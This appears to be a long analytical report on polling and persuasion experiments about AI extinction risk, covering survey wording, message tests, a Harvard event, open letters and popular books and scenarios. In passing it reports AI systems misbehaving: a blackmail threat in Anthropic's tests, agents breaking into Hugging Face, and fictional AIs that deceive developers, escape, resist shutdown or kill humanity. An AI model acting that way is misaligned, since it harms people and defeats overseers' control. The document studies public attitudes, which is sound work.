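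Questions that look almost identical can give very different results. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters the following summer, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" can mean something short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilisation, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a 26-point gap. More likely, many people have no settled opinion and form one when the pollster asks. AI researchers appear to do the same, since small changes in wording can shift their forecasts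 by decades.

### What people are afraid of

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), AI eliminating many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and growing inequality (54%).

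Chapman University in California runs an annual survey of what Americans fear. In spring 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI's harm to the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and its harm to the economy came seventh. AI's damage to the environment, jobs and personal relationships also made the top 25.

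Safety researchers study many of these dangers too, but they use "loss of control" only for AI that nobody can control. The 33% who chose autonomous agents came closest to this meaning, but they may have pictured very different things, such as a drone that picks the wrong target or a system that copies itself to other computers to avoid being switched off.

The other 52% don't necessarily reject the researchers' worry, since Quinnipiac made them choose one answer. Misuse is also a reasonable fear, and some safety researchers spend their careers trying to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. Neither answer fits the view of a researcher who expects people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they can't take them back, because nobody attacks anyone in that scenario. The 62% who told ABC that people might become unable to make decisions without AI may have been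 thinking of something similar, or of students who can't write an essay without a chatbot.

The word "control" is just as ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A nurse could take this to mean that a doctor checks what the software recommends, while a safety researcher could take it to mean that people can still shut down a system that has reason to stop them from doing so.

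One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also said people relate to *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He didn't predict this would happen, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. A poll would record his concern, but his answer to a question about human control wouldn't show whether he was thinking of trucks or killer robots.

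### Fears that people have to be asked about

Everyone who answers a poll on whether AI might end humanity hears the idea from the pollster. Far fewer people bring it up themselves. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

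Listing possible causes of human extinction makes people more likely to think of AI, but also of other threats. When YouGov asked about several causes in April 2023, at least four worried more people than AI did. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 people to choose up to three likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (YouGov, 2025).

AI also ranks low among political issues. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll ranked it among their top two, while 25% thought extinction by AI likely but didn't rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters who ranked AI that high. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had little effect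 on whether voters treated it as a political priority.

The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who expects extinction in two hundred years may worry more about a rent increase in two months. She may also doubt that any candidate would do anything about AI. The poll predates the September warnings, so voters may rank AI higher now. Still, a firmly held belief would normally affect more of a person's other answers than this one did.

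People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Pollsters can test for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "AI will never threaten humanity." If 60% agree with each version, many respondents are agreeing regardless of what the statement says.

Campaign groups sponsor some of the polls and can choose questions that hardly anyone would answer no to. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. To say no, a person would have to believe that nobody could use AI dangerously in the next few years. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction below 0.01%, could say yes without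 contradicting himself. This 63% and Politico's measure unrelated beliefs.

Since the US government renamed AI, pollsters asking about superintelligence have had to make clear which meaning they intend. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette defined it for 1,000 registered voters as AI that outperforms people in almost every field, and gave science, strategy and persuasion as examples. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition makes clear what voters were opposing, but it may also have made them more alarmed, since they were told that the system would be better than they are at strategy and persuasion just before they were asked who would be in control.

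### Slowing down, pausing and competing with China

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but we can't infer from that what they want done about it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 19% called the pace about right. AP-NORC found 64% and 27% in October. Opinion seems stable, but 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in October. YouGov found 71% in early May, but YouGov (2026) found a lower figure three weeks later with a similar question.

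Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives:

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |

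Politico's poll had no good answer for people who want AI companies to be more careful without halting their work, and some of them presumably chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered a middle option, which was the most popular of its four. CBS also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe, about twice Quinnipiac's 30%. The institute's campaigning could explain the difference, but so could its question, which let respondents support a pause without giving up a milder alternative. On a broader question, nearly three-quarters of its respondents wanted slow, heavily regulated development, which is in line with a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a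 careful approach. The options a poll offers may therefore tell readers more than who paid for it, though the funder is still worth checking.

Politicians who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. When pollsters make people choose, large majorities choose safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, while 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In the Fox News poll, two in ten favored rapid progress in order to stay ahead of countries like China. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% gave priority to safety and 12% to innovation.

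People seem to care more about the race with China when they don't have to give anything up for it. AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, and slightly less than half of adults called competing with China highly important, about twice the share who put staying ahead first in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In the CBS poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China does. Both could happen if both countries slowed down. Otherwise the two wishes conflict, and a president could cite either one as public support.

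A better test would be to ask whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, didn't see why Americans should give up a more humane approach just because another country was building the same thing. Quinnipiac came close to this test by mentioning a drawback, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is stronger evidence than support for safety in the abstract, though respondents couldn't know how long the delay would be.

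### Does the public already agree with safety researchers?

Campaigners can make a reasonable case that it does. Besides the 86% who want independent standards, Quinnipiac found that 91% think guardrails for AI are important. Most voters in the Bryson Gillette poll expected people to lose most or all control of a superintelligent system. On these questions, the public seems to agree with many safety researchers more than other computer scientists do.

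The opposing claim is that the public has reached the researchers' conclusion without their reasoning. The polls give this some support. In May 2023, about six in ten people already said that AI could threaten civilisation. Anthropic's blackmail tests and the attack on Hugging Face came later, so they can't explain that answer. But none of the polls described here asked respondents to explain how AI might escape human control, so we don't know whether they could. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and worried people may read more about AI, but the fear doesn't seem to come only from ignorance.

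Pollsters could find out more by letting people answer in their own words. YouGov has tried this in Britain with an AI interviewer, and 32% of respondents raised misuse and online harms such as scams and deepfakes. A similar interview could ask people who see a significant risk of extinction how they think it would happen.

People can also want the same policies for reasons of their own. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of them may still believe the warnings, since about half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought AI executives were sincere about the danger and only 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy. Someone who believes a company's leaders when they say their product is dangerous, but doesn't trust them to handle it, has a good reason to want independent tests, even without understanding instrumental convergence.

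The reasoning matters more when a company tries to reassure people. Suppose a developer announces that experts have examined its new model and found no sign of consciousness or hostility. This might reasonably reassure someone who fears a machine that becomes conscious and hates us, but someone who understands the argument about goals and shutdown would see that the announcement hadn't addressed it.

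## What experiments show about messages on AI risk

YouGov's polls can't be used to determine whether the open letter of spring 2023 made Americans more worried about extinction, because much else happened at the time. A randomised survey experiment can test the narrower question of whether reading a particular warning makes people rate AI as more dangerous. Researchers might recruit 2,000 people and randomly choose half to read the warning. The two halves will have much the same mix of ages, politics and earlier opinions. If the half that read the warning then rates AI as more dangerous than the other half does, the cause is either the warning or luck, and in groups this large luck can explain only a small difference.

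The result applies to people who agreed to read a text and answered questions a few minutes later. Outside the experiment, they might have skipped the text, read an angry reply to it, or forgotten it within days. Some participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. These experiments are a poor measure of awareness because researchers show the message to everyone in the treatment group. They measure concern better, and they could measure comprehension, though few have done so.

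### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords accepted that a catastrophe was possible but didn't want apocalyptic fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The same essay adds that extinction is largely a worry of wealthy countries, while misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

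Even people who fear extinction have reason to take this argument seriously. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and time it spends on rogue superintelligence is time it can't spend on software that wrongly stops people's welfare payments. The people who lost those payments can testify now, whereas nobody knows whether or when anyone will build a superintelligence. AI companies may also gain if discussion of superintelligence delays rules for the products they already sell.

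*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in this reasoning, including the claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people afraid. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives could have this effect when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

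Part of the argument is that ordinary people might care less about biased software after reading that AI could end the world. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

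Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not style.

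The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

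The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which fits the distraction argument. But Hoes and Gilardi had made 69 predictions across the three studies, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. Once they allowed for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger June study. The June results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, but a larger one is unlikely.

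This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about which risks worry them more. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the study, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried about present risks". That claim rests on ratings of what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter, rather than ratings of worry. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of present ones. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. Many participants probably gave extinction a lower impact rating because they thought it improbable, although they were asked to assume it had happened.

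The questionnaire may also have undone some of the distraction, because someone who has just read about extinction might not think of biased software until a question mentions it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice between them, but they don't report the result in the main text of their article. Another approach would be to ask people to say in their own words what worries them about AI.

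The experiments didn't test the effect on legislators, funders or newspaper editors, who have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. Britain's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report* have both dropped bias as a topic, which fits their argument, but neither decision shows that talk of extinction was the cause. A researcher could test this by offering a briefing on extinction to a random half of legislators' offices, then counting how often each half raised present harms over the following year.

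### Does human-like language matter?

Summerfield and colleagues, who criticize research on AI scheming, want scientists to be more careful with anthropomorphic language, which ascribes human thought, feeling or intention to a machine. Many others believe such language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's opinions.

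The researchers gave each participant seven or eight pages to read and analysed the answers of 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Two packets explained large language models, and two explained the recommendation systems that choose what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. In the anthropomorphic version, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

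Ninety-seven of the participants read a fifth packet of unedited warnings. It combined extracts from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues combined the answers into 13 measures, such as whom people blame when AI causes harm and whether they expect it to outperform doctors. The table shows the average change in three of these measures, all on five-point scales.

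| Packet | Humans could lose control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The anthropomorphic wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the results on 12 of the 13 measures were between about four and nine times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had some effect. The other measure was inconclusive. The researchers also cite two earlier experiments in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

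A result like this could arise because nobody changes their mind about AI in forty minutes, or because the questions were too crude to register a change. Concluding that the message had almost no effect requires evidence that the same questions can detect the effect of something stronger.

The warnings showed that opinions could change in one session and that the questions could detect it. People who read them lowered their rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85. Readers of the other packets became slightly more positive on both, so the warnings lowered opinion by about half a point compared with the other packets.

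Hou and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of the wording, but not against a small one. Their calculation depends on how large an effect they expect the wording to have if it has one. With their main assumption, 7 of the 13 measures for language models favoured "no effect". When they assumed effects half as large, only 2 did, and the rest became inconclusive. A small effect could add up for people who read such language every day.

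Agreement with statements about loss of control fell in every group, even among people who had just read warnings, because the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterward they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Hou and colleagues compared the answers before and after the warnings and called the result inconclusive. Comparing the groups with each other is fairer, since they all answered the same questions. Agreement fell by 0.15 to 0.27 points less among readers of the warnings than among readers of the language-model packets. Hou and colleagues didn't test that difference, but it suggests that the warnings made people more concerned about losing control.

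The warnings also used anthropomorphic language. Hou and colleagues could find out whether this contributed to the warnings' effect by testing a version without it.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes about a book he had co-written. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

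Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. The effect depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments:

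| Previous familiarity | Moved up | No change | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Among people who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have heard the arguments before, which would fit Field's small reading test, in which AI experts barely changed their views. "Expert" here means someone who said they knew the arguments very well, and who might not work on AI at all. Participants also described their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed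 how much they thought they had known.

The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. The organisers could have avoided some of these problems by surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it.

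The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and before Soares spoke their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the audience, unlike the researchers, were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The event therefore shows that people who are interested and already worried can become more worried in an hour. We can't infer from it how the same talk would affect people who aren't interested in the subject.

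Confidence also rose, most among people who had heard only a little, whose average went up by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The increase doesn't show that people understood more, because neither survey asked anyone to explain the argument. A good speaker can make listeners more certain without improving their understanding.

### How much can a short argument do?

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans in what its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls a "small and scrappy poll". Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a severe loss of human power, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

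Even that small rise may not be due to the arguments. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, labeled as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It raised estimates less than most of the real arguments did, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, presumably because some were being polite or not reading closely.

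In the first round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument. Only 7 people raised their estimates, while 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them. The sample was small, but the result matters for anyone planning a campaign, because people outside an experiment usually hear the other side too. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but Soares was on stage to answer them.

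The way researchers measure a change can matter more than the message. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson had people spend about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned. AI Impacts compared people's estimates before and after, and found that only 20% had raised them. The texts and questions differed, but asking people whether a text has made them more concerned encourages them to say yes. They may not remember how concerned they were three minutes earlier, and they may feel rude telling a researcher that his material had no effect.

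### Jobs, children or extinction

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject to start with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

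Asking people to rank six themes shows which messages they prefer, but not which ones change their minds. One theme has to come last even if all six would persuade them. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines did change people's ratings, though nobody checked whether those people found the headlines compelling.

The preference was also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth of the six themes. Each theme also had just three messages, so a single bad one can lower the average. The mental health theme would have come out neutral without a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

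Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and want people to sign petitions and contact politicians. They hope people who take action over jobs or children will also create demand for rules that reduce catastrophic risks. Their focus groups give some reason to doubt this, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that concern with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even people who take political action over jobs may ask for unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to keep AI under human control.

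Another option is to put present harms first and catastrophe later. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the attack on Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophes. It reports that this order worked with all four groups. However, the focus groups weren't a randomised experiment, so they can't show that the same points in another order would have done worse.

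In AI Impacts' poll, arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools, raised estimates of AI risk more than arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. Campaigners could raise concern more easily by talking about misuse, but listeners would learn less about why an AI system might resist its operators.

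### Telling people what experts think

Climate communicators often tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In experiments in 27 countries, this message made people's estimates of the agreement considerably more accurate and made them very slightly more worried, but it didn't directly increase their support for public action.

*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus on AI led people to think that scientists agreed more. People who perceived more agreement tended to be more hopeful, hold more favourable beliefs, and support AI research more. The messages described a consensus about AI that benefits society, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a message about danger. The researchers also randomly assigned the messages but not how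 hopeful people felt, so something else may have made people both more hopeful and more supportive.

Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and an accurate message about their opinions could even reassure people. Of all the arguments AI Impacts tried, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk. The argument was that experts give substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction, but participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. A reader suggested in the comments that participants adjusted their estimates toward the 5%, which seems plausible. Campaigners who list famous scientists may do better to leave out the scientists' probabilities, but their listeners would then know less about what those scientists believe.

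An accurate consensus message could instead tell people that 72% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey want more safety research. None of the experiments described here tested such a message or compared the same warning from different messengers, such as an Anthropic employee, a university professor and a nurse. The messenger could matter a good deal, since about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

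### Do people understand more afterward?

Most of these experiments didn't measure comprehension. Hou and colleagues gave participants a reading test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. One question was about what Claude had threatened to do in its blackmail message. A participant could correctly recall that it threatened to reveal an affair and still think it did so because it was afraid to die. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, which measured how well they thought they understood it.

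For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people to name possible harms from AI in healthcare and sorted the answers into 17 types. Some participants had first read a story, others had read and discussed one, and a control group had done neither. Nearly 80% of the control group's answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. People who had discussed a story gave the widest range of answers, and only they mentioned cultural or political harms.

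The researchers measured this range with entropy, a number that rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for people who had only read a story and 3.7 for those who had discussed one, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Discussion therefore seems to help people think of harms they would otherwise miss, while reading a warning may not. But naming a harm is easier than explaining how it would happen, and a long list can include very unlikely harms. The experiment was also about healthcare, which most people know from being patients, and they have no similar experience of losing control of AI.

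Researchers could ask an open-ended question instead of giving people a quiz. They could ask whether a developer answers the worry about AI resisting shutdown by assuring people that its model is neither conscious nor hostile, and why or why not.

### Support for policy, and whether it lasts

There is little evidence that warnings increase support for particular policies. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policies and a petition in their earlier experiments, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. In Wilson's pilot, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, but this result has the same weakness as his figure for concern. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

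The Harvard figures had little room to rise, and the same is true of many questions about regulation. When 91% of Americans already tell Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI are important, even an excellent message can't raise the figure much. Researchers would learn more by asking about trade-offs, such as whether people would accept a two-year delay to a medical AI system in exchange for independent testing. They could then see whether a warning changes what people are willing to give up.

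Hou and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, and AI Impacts all measured opinions within minutes or hours, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Research on political advertising gives some reason to expect them to fade. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where the governor of Texas's campaign ran its television advertisements. The advertisements had a strong effect on voters at first, but most of it faded within a week or two. The effects of an hour's discussion may last longer than those of a thirty-second advertisement, especially for people who go on to read the book. Kestin and Soares could have tested this by asking the same 89 people again a month later.

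## Campaigns, books, videos and citizens' forums

An experiment can show how a few thousand people react to a message they are paid to read, but campaigners have to win people's attention first. Since 2023 they have tried open letters, a bestselling book, an online scenario and YouTube channels. Universities and governments have given small groups of citizens several days to question experts. Most of these organisers counted signatures, views or proposals, and few checked what people had understood.

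### Open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement on AI risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

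A sentence that short gives people little to object to. Researchers with very different estimates of the risk can sign it, and so can both people who want to ban advanced AI and people whose companies are building it. But readers learn from it only that famous people are worried, not how AI would kill anyone, how likely that is, or what governments should do about it.

YouGov polled 1,001 American voters in July 2023, and 70% agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Nobody had asked these people before the statement came out, so the polls can't show whether it changed their minds. The statement may have had more effect on politicians. Eight days after it appeared, Britain announced that it would host the first AI Safety Summit, though officials had probably been discussing the idea before then.

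The Future of Life Institute's 30-word statement of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people signed at the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Future of Life Institute notes that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

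Bannon and Rice may well fear different things. The statement does not mention any particular harm, but the explanation below it, reproduced in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), lists several, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and extinction. Anyone who worries about one of these can sign without accepting the others. The conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific consensus and public support, are also open to interpretation. AI researchers disagree so much that a consensus could take decades, and the signatories did not specify how much public support is needed. The ban could therefore be short or permanent, depending on who decides when the conditions are met.

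More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident had rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. By early August, 1,324 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

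The employees wanted Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They weren't asking for one now. Their request was more practical than those in the two earlier statements, and milder than the ban. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called it the most important open letter in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

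News coverage lost the distinction between creating a way to slow AI development and actually slowing it. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Politicians haven't given the employees much of what they asked for. None of the controls in the White House accord that followed in September is a way to slow AI development.

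### A book and a scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating high-calorie food, yet it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Training might similarly produce a system that performs well in tests but has goals its makers never intended. If the system were much more capable than people, it could take the resources it needed, and people would not get a second chance to fix it.

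In the middle of the book they tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer and eventually wipes out humanity. They don't claim that events will happen this way. They compare themselves to someone who predicts that a chess champion will beat an amateur but can't predict the moves. The comparison explains why the details of the story could all be wrong without refuting the book. It also assumes that people and the AI will be opponents, which is the part critics dispute most.

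The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and won praise from the actor Stephen Fry and from Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also take the risk seriously. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on AI improving so suddenly that nobody can learn from earlier failures, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend this assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill thought they relied too much on the comparison with evolution, since developers can test and retrain a system in ways that evolution can't.

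The online scenario *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, is written entirely as a story. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. When staff find signs that a newer system is deceiving them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing China, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of the technology, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

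Writing a forecast as a month-by-month story helps forecasters notice when two of their assumptions clash. Readers can point to the step they find implausible, which they can't do with a bare claim that AI "could escape control". A story can also correct the idea that a dangerous machine must be conscious or hateful by showing an ordinary training process going wrong.

The main objection is that details make a story more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's average answer was more than three times as high, even though an invasion followed by a break can't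 be more likely than a break for any reason. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can fairly reply that many other sequences would end in the same place, but readers remember the sequence in the story.

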